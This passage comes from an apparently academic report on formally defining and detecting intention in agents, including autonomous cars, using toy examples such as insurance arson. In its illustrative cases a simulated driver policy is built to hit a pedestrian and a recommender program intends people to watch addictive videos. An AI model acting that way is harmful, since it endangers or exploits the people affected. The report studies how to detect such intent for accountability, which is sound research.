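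In the garage model, whether Bob intends the loss of the car on Ward and colleagues' definition depends on the choice of variables. He does not intend it when the fire and the car have separate variables. Merging them into a single variable, "the garage and the car burn", changes nothing about Bob or the fire, but he now intends the combined outcome. This is because guaranteeing that outcome makes leaving worth 10 − 3 = 7, which is more than the 6 he gets from burning.

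The car is a fairly easy case, because someone could move it or make it fireproof. Suppose that instead of parking there, Alice had painted a mural on the garage wall, and that losing it would lower Bob's utility by 3. If the wall and the mural are separate variables, the numbers are the same as before, so he does not intend to destroy the mural. But the mural is just paint on the wall he means to burn, and it is hard to believe that he intends to destroy the wall but not the mural.

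Ward and colleagues' definition can still separate the two, because it only requires us to imagine the mural destroyed and the garage left standing, as if someone had painted over the mural. Ashton's counterfactual test is harder to apply because it depends on what Bob would do if burning the wall could not destroy the mural. To work that out, we would have to decide how much he values an intact painting on a wall that no longer exists. Ashton notices a similar difficulty in the aircraft case, where Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition requires a utility for an impossible outcome, an insurance payment without an explosion. Whether the owner intends the explosion can depend on the utility chosen.

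A modeller therefore needs a rule for when to use separate variables, and each of the obvious rules has a drawback:

- **Follow the agent's own thinking.** Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a single variable for an agent who cannot imagine one event without the other. But then the aircraft owner could escape the charge of intending the deaths by learning to think about the plane and its passengers separately.
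- **Separate events only if one could realistically happen without the other.** This joins the explosion to the deaths. It also joins the garage to the car if the fire is certain to spread, so it turns every certain side effect into part of the means and leaves double effect with nothing to protect.
- **Separate an effect from what it consists of.** The fire has to travel to the car, so losing the car is a further event, whereas losing the mural is part of losing the wall. This gives plausible answers about Bob. But the explosion causes the passengers' deaths, if only by an instant, so the owner does not intend them.

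The last rule best fits the idea of a causal graph, since an arrow should stand for causation and not for one event being part of another. Adopting it means giving up on showing that the aircraft owner intends to kill, which is a serious loss only if he must intend the deaths to be guilty of murder.

### What Bob intends and what he answers for

Suppose Alice says that Bob knew her car would burn and therefore intended to destroy it, while his brother says that Bob merely foresaw its destruction. They may agree on every fact about Bob, including what he would do if the car survived the fire. They probably disagree about whether he should be held responsible for the car in the same way as for the garage.

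*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that legal intent has never simply described inner mental states. It presents intent as a normative tool for allocating blame and managing risk, and says that courts often impute intent to people and sometimes treat it as a fiction. Lord Steyn's judgment partly supports this reading, since he notes that "intent" need not have precisely the same meaning in every context of the criminal law. But the test he approved still concerns the defendant's mind, because it depends on what the defendant appreciated. The test requires knowledge, and treating that knowledge as intention makes a murder conviction possible.

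The law can also punish people for harm they foresaw without classifying it as intended. The Model Penal Code does this with its category of knowledge. In England, criminal damage can be committed recklessly as well as intentionally, so a court could convict Bob of destroying the car without deciding whether he intended to. Oblique intent matters mainly for murder and a few other offences for which recklessness is not enough.

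So we can consistently hold that Bob is fully responsible for the loss of the car but does not intend it. This describes him better than saying that he intended it, because it distinguishes what he would try to bring about from what he would put up with. It also means that a ban on intending harm is not enough to prevent harm. Ashton expects algorithms to do things that would be crimes more often as side effects than as aims, and a program forbidden only to aim at destroying cars could still burn them to collect insurance. Forbidding it to cause harm obliquely would stop that, but a program that foresaw everything would then also have to leave the child in the burning house whenever the fall was sure to injure her.

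## Intention as choosing the policy most likely to reach an outcome

The accounts so far depend on what Bob wants or believes. Someone investigating a crash by a driverless car may know neither, because a program that learned by trial and reward contains no list of its goals. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) instead compares how likely a crash was under the program's policy with how likely it would have been under other policies. The closer the program's policy comes to making a crash as likely as possible, the stronger the evidence that the program was acting to cause one.

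### The best and worst policies

Their agent follows a deterministic policy in a Markov decision process. It has no memory, so its action depends only on the current state. Like Rao and Georgeff, they treat an intention as a set of states the agent has committed to reaching, such as all the states in which the car has hit a pedestrian.

If an agent knows its environment perfectly and intends an outcome, its policy must make that outcome as likely as any policy could from every state. A driver who knew how to make a collision more likely and didn't do so was not aiming to collide. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, so meeting it in some state is only evidence of intentional behaviour there.

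Few real agents would meet it, because sensors are imprecise and models of other road users are often wrong. So Cano Córdoba and colleagues replace the condition with a score. For a state *s*, let *P*(*s*) be the probability that the agent's policy sooner or later reaches the outcome. Let *P*max(*s*) and *P*min(*s*) be the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could achieve from there. The scope of agency is the gap between the best and the worst:

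σ(*s*) = *P*max(*s*) − *P*min(*s*)

The intention quotient gives the position of the agent's own policy within that gap:

ρ(*s*) = (*P*(*s*) − *P*min(*s*)) / (*P*max(*s*) − *P*min(*s*))

The quotient is 1 when no policy would have made the outcome more likely, and 0 when none would have made it less likely. If the scope is 0, the agent's choice of policy doesn't affect the outcome's probability, and the quotient is undefined because it would be 0 divided by 0.

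For a sequence of states, the scope is the plain average of the scopes along the way. The quotient is an average weighted by scope, so states where the agent had more influence count for more:

ρ(sequence) = Σ σ(*s*)ρ(*s*) / Σ σ(*s*)

The investigator also chooses three thresholds, one for the scope and two for the quotient. If the scope is below its threshold, there is not enough evidence either way. Otherwise, a quotient at or above the upper threshold is evidence of intentional behaviour, a quotient at or below the lower threshold is evidence of non-intentional behaviour, and anything in between is inconclusive.

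The case of an assassin who fires from very far away shows why the method uses two numbers. If his best shot has a 1 per cent chance of killing and he takes it, his quotient is 1 but his scope is only 0.01. The method therefore gives no finding on whether he intends the death, although he plainly does.

The investigator must also decide which policies to compare. Suppose a driver has a 40 per cent chance of a collision, and the chances for other moving cars range from 30 to 50 per cent. The driver's quotient is 0.5. Including a parked car, which can't hit anyone, raises the quotient to 0.8, although the driver has done nothing different. Cano Córdoba and colleagues exclude unreasonably slow cars to keep the comparison fair. The choice of policies can change the verdict, as can the choice of a reference set in Ward and colleagues' definition.

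### A collision at a crosswalk

To demonstrate the method, Cano Córdoba and colleagues simulated a car hitting a pedestrian at a crosswalk. A parked truck blocked the car's view, and part of the road was slippery. At each step the car could brake, accelerate or coast, with partly random effects on its speed. The pedestrian moved at random by up to a metre, but tended to use the crosswalk and keep out of the car's way. The model had about 120,000 states, and they used probabilistic model checking to calculate the exact highest and lowest probabilities of a collision.

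They set the quotient thresholds at 0.25 and 0.75 and the scope threshold at 0.5. They also excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. Over the sequence of states that led to the collision, the first driver had a quotient of 0.73 but a scope of only 0.18. The safest and the most dangerous driving would have led to a collision almost equally often, so the crash was weak evidence about the driver.

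They then generated counterfactual scenarios that keep the movements of the car and the pedestrian the same up to the collision but change the surroundings. They varied where the slippery stretch began and ended, how slippery it was, how careless the pedestrian was about the car, and whether the truck was there. For each position along the way, they recalculated how likely a collision was under the driver's policy and under the best and worst policies. This shows how the driver's policy would have compared with the other two at the same spot if, for example, the road had been dry and the view clear.

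They added these scenarios five at a time until the evidence passed the thresholds or the total reached 100. With five added, the first driver's quotient averaged 0.78 over repeated runs and its scope averaged 0.33. With twenty added, the averages were 0.84 and 0.50, enough for a finding of intentional behaviour. They then compared three drivers. *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba's 2025 doctoral thesis, describes the drivers' designs more fully.

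| Driver | Scenarios analysed | Quotient | Scope | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the end of the street and hits the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Intentional |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Non-intentional |

The quotients match the drivers' designs, and the scenarios with a high scope separate drivers that the original crash could not. But Cano Córdoba built both the drivers and the crash by hand to illustrate the method, and writes that a fuller validation would involve asking people to judge the drivers' intentions. The study also has no driver for whom hitting the pedestrian is a certain side effect of getting something else, as in Bob's case.

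Both the 2023 paper and the thesis define a collision as the pedestrian being within 5 metres of the car along the road *or* across it. Taken literally, this means the car has hit a pedestrian who is 40 metres ahead in the same lane, so the "or" should presumably be "and".

### Changes in the thesis

The thesis turns the condition for agents with perfect knowledge into a definition: an agent intends an outcome if *and only if* its policy makes the outcome as likely as possible from every state. This definition is much too broad. Burning the garage makes the payment as likely as possible, but also the fire, the ruined garage and the ruined car, so by this definition Bob intends all four. He also intends the sun to rise tomorrow, since no policy of his could make that more likely. In the scored version, the scope of agency excludes the sunrise, because Bob's scope there is 0, but it doesn't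 exclude the ruined car.

Other changes are more helpful. The thesis describes outcomes by logical formulas, so an investigator can ask about combinations such as "the car has hit someone and has not stopped". It allows averages over any set of states, such as all those near a wall, to judge whether a car means to crash into it. It also defines commitment as a quotient that stays high while the outcome is possible but not yet assured.

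The thesis also proves that the quotient for avoiding an outcome is 1 minus the quotient for reaching it. Bob therefore scores 0 for avoiding the loss of Alice's car when he burns the garage, the same as someone who wants the car destroyed. The score can't represent his regret, because his regret doesn't change what he does.

The thesis lists three reasons why an agent that intends an outcome might not follow the best policy for reaching it. Its training may have stopped too early, it may have trained on a slightly different model of the environment, or it may be balancing several goals. In each case, the thesis holds that the agent still demonstrates the intention if its policy is close to the best one. The thesis leaves the analysis of conflicting intentions to future work.

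### The garage and the shed

In the garage model, burning makes the payment certain and leaving makes it impossible. The scope for the payment is therefore 1, and since Bob burns the garage, the quotient is also 1. Both values are the same for the loss of the car. No choice of thresholds can separate the two outcomes, because the score depends only on probabilities and they have the same probability under every policy.

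Now add a second state, in which Alice's car stands beside an uninsured shed. Burning the shed would destroy the car and earn Bob nothing, so it would be worth −3 − 1 = −4 to him, and he leaves it alone. He could have destroyed the car and didn't, so his quotient for its loss is 0 here. Nothing he does to the shed can get him paid, so the payment has a scope of 0 and this state has no weight in its average. Treating the two states as one sequence gives these results:

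| Outcome | Garage: scope, quotient | Shed: scope, quotient | Weighted quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurance is paid | 1, 1 | 0, none | 1 |
| Alice's car is destroyed | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| There is a fire | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5 |

(The two states have to be separate occasions. If Bob went on from the shed to the garage, his chance of being paid, calculated at the shed, would include what he does later.)

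The score for the car falls to 0.5 while the score for the payment stays at 1. An observer who sees only the garage can't tell Bob's end from its side effect. She needs another state in which one can happen without the other. Ward and colleagues imagine that the payment doesn't depend on Bob's choice, and the shed is an actual case where it doesn't. The two approaches also agree if Bob has a grudge. If he valued the loss of the car at 2, he would burn the shed as well, for a gain of 1, and the car would score 1. If he valued it at only 0.5, he would leave the shed alone.

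However, the fire gets the same score as the car, even though Bob intends the fire as his means, because he wants a fire only where it will get him paid. A third state, with an insured garage and no car nearby, would raise the fire's score to two thirds and leave the car's at 0.5. But the fire would still score lower than the payment, and each further shed would lower the fire's score again. An investigator would do better to ask about "a fire in an insured building", but she can choose that description only if she already suspects what the fire is for.

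Intention is also hard to detect when two outcomes move Bob to act only in combination. In the earlier case, setting a fire costs him 11 and he values the loss of the car at 2. Burning the garage beside the car is worth 1 to him, so he does it. He would not burn the garage with no car nearby, which would be worth −1, or the shed, which would be worth −9. Over the three states, the payment and the car both score 0.5, which is inconclusive. On Ward and colleagues' definition, he intends both, since neither would have been enough alone.

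The thresholds also make the verdict on one outcome depend on how many states the investigator includes to test another. With one garage and one shed, the payment's average scope is 0.5, just enough for a finding that Bob acted intentionally. The car's score of 0.5 is inconclusive. Using three sheds lowers it to 0.25, low enough for a finding that he did not act intentionally, but the payment's average scope also falls to 0.25, so there is no longer a finding about the payment. Adding two insured garages with no car nearby would restore that finding.

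### Evidence of intention

Cano Córdoba and colleagues say they measure only evidence of intentional behaviour, and that this evidence is incomplete because a policy does not reveal what the agent believes. The thesis illustrates this with a car that misreads 30 km/h speed limit signs as 80. The car accelerates to 80 km/h exactly where the limit is 30, so it scores as if it meant to break the limit, although it is trying to obey it.

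The thesis argues that the method is still useful for accountability, because the faulty car is as dangerous to other road users as one that speeds on purpose. That is a good reason to take both cars off the road, but not to say that both intend to speed. The difference matters for repairs, because a better sign reader would slow down the faulty car but not the one that speeds on purpose.

A high quotient can also be weak evidence of intention when the agent knows everything. Bob's quotient for the loss of the car is 1, which we would expect whether he wanted to destroy the car or only wanted the money, so it gives no reason to prefer either explanation. Since more than one set of utilities can fit the same choice, a high quotient is good evidence only if the investigator has looked at states where the likely alternative utilities would have led to different behaviour. The crosswalk study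 does this for its reckless driver by changing the road and the pedestrian, but the method doesn't require it and stops once the numbers pass the thresholds.

A quotient in the middle of the range is even harder to interpret. The thesis suggests that negligent and reckless drivers will score there, as the driver who ignored the pedestrian did. Bob also scores 0.5 for the car, but he was neither careless nor unaware, since he knew for certain that the garage fire would destroy it.

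### Agents that pursue a goal badly

An agent can act in order to reach an outcome and still fall far short of the best policy for reaching it. One reason is that the best policy may cost too much. Suppose the insurer suspects amateur fires and pays for only 60 per cent of them, but always pays if a professional sets the fire. Hiring the professional raises the total cost of a fire from 1 to 9. Burning the garage himself is worth 6 − 3 − 1 = 2 to Bob, and hiring the professional is worth 10 − 3 − 9 = −2, so he does it himself. His quotient for the payment is then 0.6, which is inconclusive. The car burns either way, so his quotient for its loss is 1, which is higher than his quotient for the payment, even though the loss is a side effect and the payment is the only thing he wanted.

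Bob falls short of the best policy for getting paid because he would have to give up too much to follow it, not because he is acting for some other reason. The thesis allows for agents that balance several goals, but its requirement that their policy be close to the best one fails here, because how close an agent comes depends on what it would have to give up for the last improvement.

False beliefs have a similar effect. If Bob pours water on the garage thinking it is petrol, his quotient is 0 for both the fire and the payment, although he is doing all he can to bring them about. Ashton requires that intent be independent of success. The quotient meets this requirement when an agent is unlucky, since it uses probabilities and not results, but not when the agent is wrong about how the world works.

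The intention quotient handles poor odds better than a plain probability. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) score an intention by the probability that the agent will attain a goal the investigator has proposed. They estimate this probability from observed behaviour, so they don't need access to the policy. The distant assassin scores about 0.01 on such a measure, however carefully he aims, but his intention quotient is 1.

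In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) designed a measure that does not assume the agent is good at reaching its goal. For every level of success an agent could have, they find the most random policy that achieves it. They then take the one of these policies that best predicts what the agent does. The score is how much better this policy predicts the agent's behavior than random guessing does, measured in log probability.

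In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores log 2, or 0.69. If it does so 80 per cent of the time, it scores 0.19. The same definitions give scores for two other mice, and the table compares these scores with the intention quotient, averaged over the cheese's two positions.

| The mouse | Intention quotient | Goal-directedness |
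|---|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 1 | 0.69 |
| Goes towards it 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.19 |
| Always goes left | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always goes away from it | 0 | 0.69 |

Goal-directedness handles the mouse that always goes left better than the quotient does, since the quotient is 0.5 even though the mouse isn't responding to the cheese. Goal-directedness also detects a mouse that tries to reach the cheese but always goes the wrong way because its sense of smell is reversed. But a mouse that hates cheese would behave the same way and get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues note that their measure rates avoiding a goal as highly as pursuing it, and suggest adding a minus sign to the score of policies that do worse than chance. The mouse with the reversed sense of smell would then count as avoiding cheese.

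Their measure also separates the payment from the car more clearly than the quotient does. If Bob is equally likely to face the garage or the shed, he scores 0.35 for the payment and 0 for the loss of the car, because assuming that he wants to destroy the car predicts his two choices no better than a coin toss. But the measure doesn't solve the problem of cost. When Bob can hire the professional, burning the garage himself scores only 0.01 for the payment and 0.41 for the loss of the car. If the goal is the payment minus the cost of the fire, burning the garage himself is the single best option, and he gets the highest possible score for three options, log 3 or 1.10. But an investigator who knew those costs could have asked directly why he chose to burn the garage.

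## Whether determinism rules out intention

Asking why Bob burned his garage assumes that he chose to, and a sceptic can deny that an agent with a deterministic policy chooses anything. Bob's policy allows only one action in his state, so perhaps he had no alternative. If he knows his policy, perhaps he merely predicts the fire. And if his action fits several aims equally well, perhaps nothing makes any one of them his actual aim. Ties between policies cause a more technical problem, because a formal definition can then fail to identify an intention that the agent has.

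### Whether Bob could have done otherwise

Ashton's definition of direct intent requires that the agent could have chosen a different action. The sceptic points out that Bob's policy assigns zero probability to leaving the garage alone. If an agent could not have taken an action that its policy assigned zero probability, Bob could not have left the garage alone, and so he intended nothing.

The weak step is the inference from chances to options. Ashton writes the matching condition for moral responsibility as *R*(*A*) \ {*a*} ≠ ∅, which means that the range of possible actions must include at least one besides the chosen action *a*. Bob's range is {burn, leave}, and his policy selects one member without removing the other. He knows how to leave the garage alone, nothing would stop him, and he would do it if the insurer stopped paying. Someone having a seizure has no such option, whatever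 she wants.

The modeller still has to decide which acts belong in the range. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* discusses a man who acts with a gun to his head. If the model lists only the act demanded of him, he does not intend it. If the model also lists refusing and being shot, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say he does. The modeller can choose between these models without knowing how predictable the man is, because the choice depends on what we count as a real option.

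We can test the sceptic's argument by giving Bob some randomness. Ward and colleagues model a random policy as a deterministic one with a private random input. Suppose this input makes Bob leave the garage alone in 1 case out of 100. Both actions now have a positive probability, and his expected utility falls from 6 to 5.94. If the payment were guaranteed in the cases where he burns the garage, always leaving it alone would be worth 9.9, so on Definition 6 he intends the payment in those cases. He also intends the fire but not the loss of the car, so all three verdicts are the same as without the random input.

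The input probably makes no difference to whether Bob intends the outcome, because it carries no information about money or fires, and when he does strike the match, he does so for the same reason as before. More randomness seems to weaken the case for intention. Learning programs often begin by trying actions at random, and Ashton finds it hard to say that a program intends the results at that stage, because it is acting to find out what they are.

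In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which Ashton describes, the Singapore Court of Appeal treated determinism as relevant to whose state of mind it should examine, not to whether a program can intend an outcome. Trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the going rate. The programmer of one of them had set the price nine months earlier, for use when the market supplied no data. The exchange argued that the trades were void because the other side knew they rested on a mistake. The court reasoned that the programs were deterministic, so it should look at what the programmer had in mind when he wrote the code. This was sensible because he had chosen the price himself, but he would still have chosen it if a random delay before each trade had made the program less predictable. A program that has learned its policy can be just as deterministic without any programmer having chosen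 what it does.

### What an incompatibilist can say

Incompatibilists hold that nobody acts freely if the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. They can object that listing "leave" in a model does not show that Bob could have left. He would have left if he had wanted something else, but in a deterministic world he could not have wanted anything else. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say in a footnote that they ignore this issue and assume that agents always have choices.

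The fact that adding a random input to a policy does not create intention is not evidence against incompatibilists. They do not usually think that a coin toss makes anyone free, because they require the agent, rather than chance, to settle what happens. The objection that determinism rules out intention therefore needs a better answer.

However, their objection concerns a deterministic world, not a deterministic policy. Bob could follow a fixed policy in a world where the insurer's decisions depend on chance, and a program that acts on pseudorandom numbers could have an unpredictable policy in a deterministic world. If the objection succeeds, it applies to human beings as much as to programs, whatever their policies.

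Inferring a lack of intention from a lack of freedom also requires a further premise. Suppose an addict who can't resist a drug picks a lock to reach it. He chooses tools that suit the lock, and would stop if someone handed him the drug. An incompatibilist can deny that he acts freely and still accept that he picks the lock in order to get the drug. To deny that he has this purpose, she would have to hold that only free agents act for reasons. Her position is stronger if "intent" means the state of mind that makes someone culpable, as it often does in law, because culpability plausibly requires freedom.

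### Predicting and intending

Suppose Bob has read his own policy and knows he will burn the garage. The sceptic says he is then in the same position as someone who knows it will rain. Elizabeth Anscombe's distinction between intentions and predictions offers a reply. Linne (2019) explains in *Intention and Reasons for Action* that evidence justifies a prediction, whereas an agent justifies a statement of intention by giving reasons for acting. "It will take me two hours to get to work" is a prediction, while "I am calling a taxi to go to my grandmother's house" states an intention, since it gives the purpose of the call.

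Intentions and predictions also differ in what counts as an error. In an example of Anscombe's, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, he should correct the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the shopper's mistake is in what he bought.

Bob could come to know about the fire in either way. He might find from old records that he has burned every insured garage he ever owned, and conclude that he will burn this one. Or he might calculate that burning it is worth 6 to him, and so decide to burn it. If he then learns that the insurer is bankrupt, the records still support the prediction unless they include a case with a bankrupt insurer. The calculation now gives −4, so he decides not to burn the garage. If his act follows the calculation, he can also predict it by reading his policy, but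 he acts because of the calculation, not the prediction.

Having the thought "I will do this" is not enough for intention. Linne recounts an example that Anscombe took from Wittgenstein, in which leaves blowing about in the wind say "now I will go this way". The leaves would go the same way without the thought. Bob's desires and beliefs, by contrast, affect what he does, even though his policy is fixed.

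### Probabilities for one's own options

Some decision theorists think an agent can't predict its own choice while still deliberating. Isaac Levi claimed that deliberation crowds out prediction, and Wolfgang Spohn held that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the agent's own acts.

One argument for this view concerns bets. A standard way to measure someone's confidence that an event will happen is to see how much she will pay for a ticket that wins if it does. Bob will pay almost 1 for a ticket that pays 1 if he burns the garage, because he prefers to burn it anyway and can make the ticket win. He will pay nothing for a ticket that pays 1 if he leaves, but he would leave if that ticket paid 7. We can learn Bob's preferences from these prices, but nothing further about how likely he thinks each act is.

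Levi also argued that an action is no longer an option for an agent once the agent is certain it won't take it. If Bob is certain that he will choose rationally and knows that burning is best, then burning is his only option, and a rule to choose the best option would exclude nothing.

Critics such as James Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek reply that an agent can predict her own act while deliberating about it. A diner may be almost sure that she will order the fish, as she always does, and still read the menu. If her friend can put the chance at 95 per cent, it is hard to see why she could not do the same. On this view, bets are a poor way to measure an agent's beliefs about her own acts.

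On Levi's view, an agent that always knew its whole policy could never deliberate. That may not prevent it from intending outcomes, because people often act on decisions they have already made. If Bob decides on Monday to burn the garage on Friday, he may be certain all week that he will. On Friday he has nothing left to deliberate about, but he still burns it for the money. The critics seem right that such certainty is possible, and Bob's case suggests that an agent can have it and still intend what it does, so Levi's view may not help the sceptic.

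### The value of an act one will not perform

Certainty about one's own act does cause a mathematical problem. Many decision theories value an act by conditional probability, asking how likely each result is given that the agent performs the act. Bob is certain that he will not leave the garage alone, so the probability of being paid given that he leaves is

P(paid | leave) = P(paid and leave) / P(leave) = 0 / 0,

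which is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, describe this as a divide-by-zero error. If Bob can't assign a value to leaving, he can't prefer burning to it, and accounts based on reasons for choosing would have nothing to compare.

An intervention avoids dividing by the probability that Bob leaves, because it sets *B* to 0 regardless of what he would do under his policy. The other equations of the garage model then give leaving a value of 0. Definition 6 avoids the division in the same way, by substituting another policy for the agent's own.

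Adding a little uncertainty would define the conditional probability but not make it useful. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always goes left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. The agent expects that if it went right, it would be insane, with many bad consequences, so it keeps going left.

Bob could make the same mistake. Suppose only a stroke would ever stop him from striking the match, the chance of a stroke is one in a million, and having one is worth −50 to him. A regulator now bans the payment, so burning is worth −4. If Bob uses conditional probability, leaving implies that he has had a stroke, so leaving is worth −50 and he burns the garage for no gain. If he instead treats his decision as an intervention, the probability of a stroke stays at one in a million, so leaving is worth almost exactly 0 and he leaves.

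### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that chooses by proving statements about its own choice can go wrong even without uncertainty. In the five-and-ten problem, a program can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. The program is deterministic and knows its own source code. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, it looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

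If the program searches for long enough, it takes the five, although we would expect it to find no such proof, since it gets whichever bill it takes. The explanation relies on Löb's theorem, by which a system that can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" can also prove *P*. Here, *P* is the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0".

1. Suppose *P* is provable. The program eventually finds the proof and takes the five, because 5 is more than 0.
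2. It then gets 5, so the first half of *P* is true.
3. The second half is also true. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, and the program does not take the ten.
4. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The program can prove this too, by reasoning through the same steps.
5. By Löb's theorem, *P* is therefore provable. The program finds the proof and takes the five.

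Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking longer does not help the program, because that is how it finds the proof. They add that looking for short proofs first works in this simple world but not in general, since spurious proofs can stay short as the world gets harder to predict. Doubt about the situation does not solve the problem either, because a program that is 95 per cent sure it faces this choice can make the same mistake when it reasons about that case.

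Another remedy is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns what follows. This often works, but a rare random act can have different results from a habit. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an applicant for a job as a security guard faces an interviewer who can read her character. She might lose little by stealing once, unpredictably, but she wouldn't get the job if she were the kind of person who steals.

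*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) reports a remedy that needs no randomness. If the agent ever proves that it will take the five, it takes the ten instead. Such a proof would then have a false conclusion, so a sound system can't contain one. The program can therefore no longer prove in advance that it won't take the ten, and it was that proof that made the second half of *P* trivially true. The repaired program is still deterministic, so the fault came from how the original program used knowledge of its own act, and a fixed policy doesn't force an agent to reason that way.

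Whether the faulty program intends to get five dollars depends on what we take as its model of the world. If we use the statement it proved, taking the ten is worth 0. Guaranteeing it five dollars would make taking the ten worth 5, the same as taking the five, so it intends to get five dollars under Definition 6. If its model instead contains the correct equation, under which it gets the bill it takes, then taking the ten is already better without any guarantee, so there is no reason for its choice under Definition 6.

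A structural model usually avoids this difficulty because someone outside the problem has drawn it and left the decision open. Demski and Garrabrant observe that separating the agent from its world in this way solves most of the problem. An agent inside the world has to find that separation for itself, and they don't claim to know how people do it. We can address the puzzle about foreseen effects without knowing this, because Bob can foresee everything that would follow from each of his options without first working out which one he will take.

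### Two Bobs who make the same choice

Suppose a second, spiteful Bob cares nothing about the insurance payment but hates Alice and values the loss of her car at 7. The effort of burning the garage subtracts 1, so burning it is worth 7 − 1 = 6 to him, the same as to the original, greedy Bob. Both burn the garage, and even their value functions agree.

Under Definition 6, they still have different intentions. If the loss of the car were guaranteed, leaving would be worth 7 to the spiteful Bob, so he intends that loss. He also intends the fire, as his means. He does not intend the payment or the destruction of the garage, since guaranteeing either without a fire would leave him with 0. The sceptic objects that they both make the same choice, which can't support such different verdicts.

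That is true, but determinism doesn't cause the problem. Suppose both men choose with some noise, taking the better of two options more often when the gap between them is larger. The gap is 6 for both men, so a common formula for noisy choice gives the same probability of burning for each, 1 / (1 + e^−6), or about 99.75 per cent, and watching them make this choice a million times would not reveal which was which.

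To tell them apart, we have to change something that matters differently to them. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is the value of burning and the second is the value of leaving.

| Change to the situation | Greedy Bob | Spiteful Bob | Who burns the garage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 0 | 6, 0 | Both |
| Setting the fire takes 2 more units of effort | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | Both |
| A regulator bans the payment | −4, 0 | 6, 0 | Only the spiteful Bob |
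| The car is fireproof | 9, 0 | −1, 0 | Only the greedy Bob |
| The insurer will pay in any case | 6, 10 | 6, 0 | Only the spiteful Bob |
| A scrapyard will crush the car in any case | 6, −3 | 6, 7 | Only the greedy Bob |

Making the fire harder to set doesn't help distinguish the men's aims, because it affects both men equally. The other four changes separate the payment from the car, as the uninsured shed did. So each man has a definite aim, although their actions don't reveal it in the one state where they act alike. If their policies also cover the altered situations, the policies differ. If they cover only the original situation, we also need to know the men's utilities to identify their aims.

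Beliefs complicate the comparison, as they did for the car that misread speed limit signs. A man who burns the garage despite the ban may be spiteful, or he may want the money and not know about the ban.

### Which behaviour a goal can pick out

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, study how far behaviour alone limits the beliefs and goals we can attribute to a system. The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of explaining a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. The paper describes a system by how it acts, possibly with some randomness, in response to what it senses. An observer then imagines an environment that the system might believe it is in and a signal of success. These attributed beliefs and goals fit if no other behaviour would be more likely to succeed at least once in the imagined environment, which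 need not resemble the real one.

Every system fits some description of this kind, if only a trivial one. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the companion paper by the same three researchers, proves that a policy is deterministic if and only if some such description fits it and no other policy.

A random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones. If the mixture is optimal, each policy in it is optimal too, so no description can single out the mixture as the only optimal policy. For a deterministic policy, the observer can always imagine an environment in which any departure from it makes success impossible, so that it is the only optimal policy.

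This reverses the sceptic's suspicion, since a goal and a set of beliefs can fully specify every deterministic policy and no others. But the result gives little support to the claim that deterministic agents have intentions. It applies to thermostats as well as people. The description used in the proof is only that the agent believes it must do exactly what it does, and McGregor and colleagues suspect that such descriptions will rarely be useful. Although the description specifies a single policy, that policy generally fits many other descriptions, some of them very different in character, as in the example of the two Bobs.

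The result also assumes that the system has no limits such as poor memory. McGregor and colleagues discuss the absent-minded driver, a standard problem about choice without memory. In a simple version, a driver must take the second exit to get home but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. Tossing a coin at each exit gets him home a quarter of the time, the best he can do. He tosses the coin in order to get home, so an agent can act for a purpose through a random policy as well as a deterministic one.

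### When two policies are equally good

Ties can hide an intention from a formal definition. The following analysis is this report's own.

Suppose Bob can light the fire with a match or a lighter. Both take the same effort, so each is worth 6. He uses the match because his policy breaks ties by taking the first option on the list, but he still burns the garage for the money.

The lighter is already as good as the match, so every guarantee is unnecessary when we compare the two, and Definition 6 allows no unnecessary guarantees. That seems right, since no outcome explains why he used the match rather than the lighter. When we compare the match with leaving, however, guaranteeing the payment is necessary, because it raises the value of leaving from 0 to 10.

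What Bob intends depends on how we test whether a guarantee is necessary. On the more natural reading of Definition 6, we keep to the same alternative throughout, and Bob intends the payment when we compare burning with leaving. If a guarantee must instead be necessary for every alternative, the lighter makes every guarantee unnecessary, and Bob intends nothing.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition has the second form, because it always uses the best alternative in the reference set. If the set includes the lighter, the definition implies that Bob does not intend to affect whether he is paid. They can avoid this result by comparing his act only with a default such as leaving, an approach they suggest for other reasons.

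The recommender program has a similar tie, between showing addictive videos and matching each person's taste. Ward and colleagues conclude that the program intends people to watch. This follows if we keep to the same alternative, such as always showing comedy. On the other reading, it follows only if the reference set leaves out the policy of matching each person's taste.

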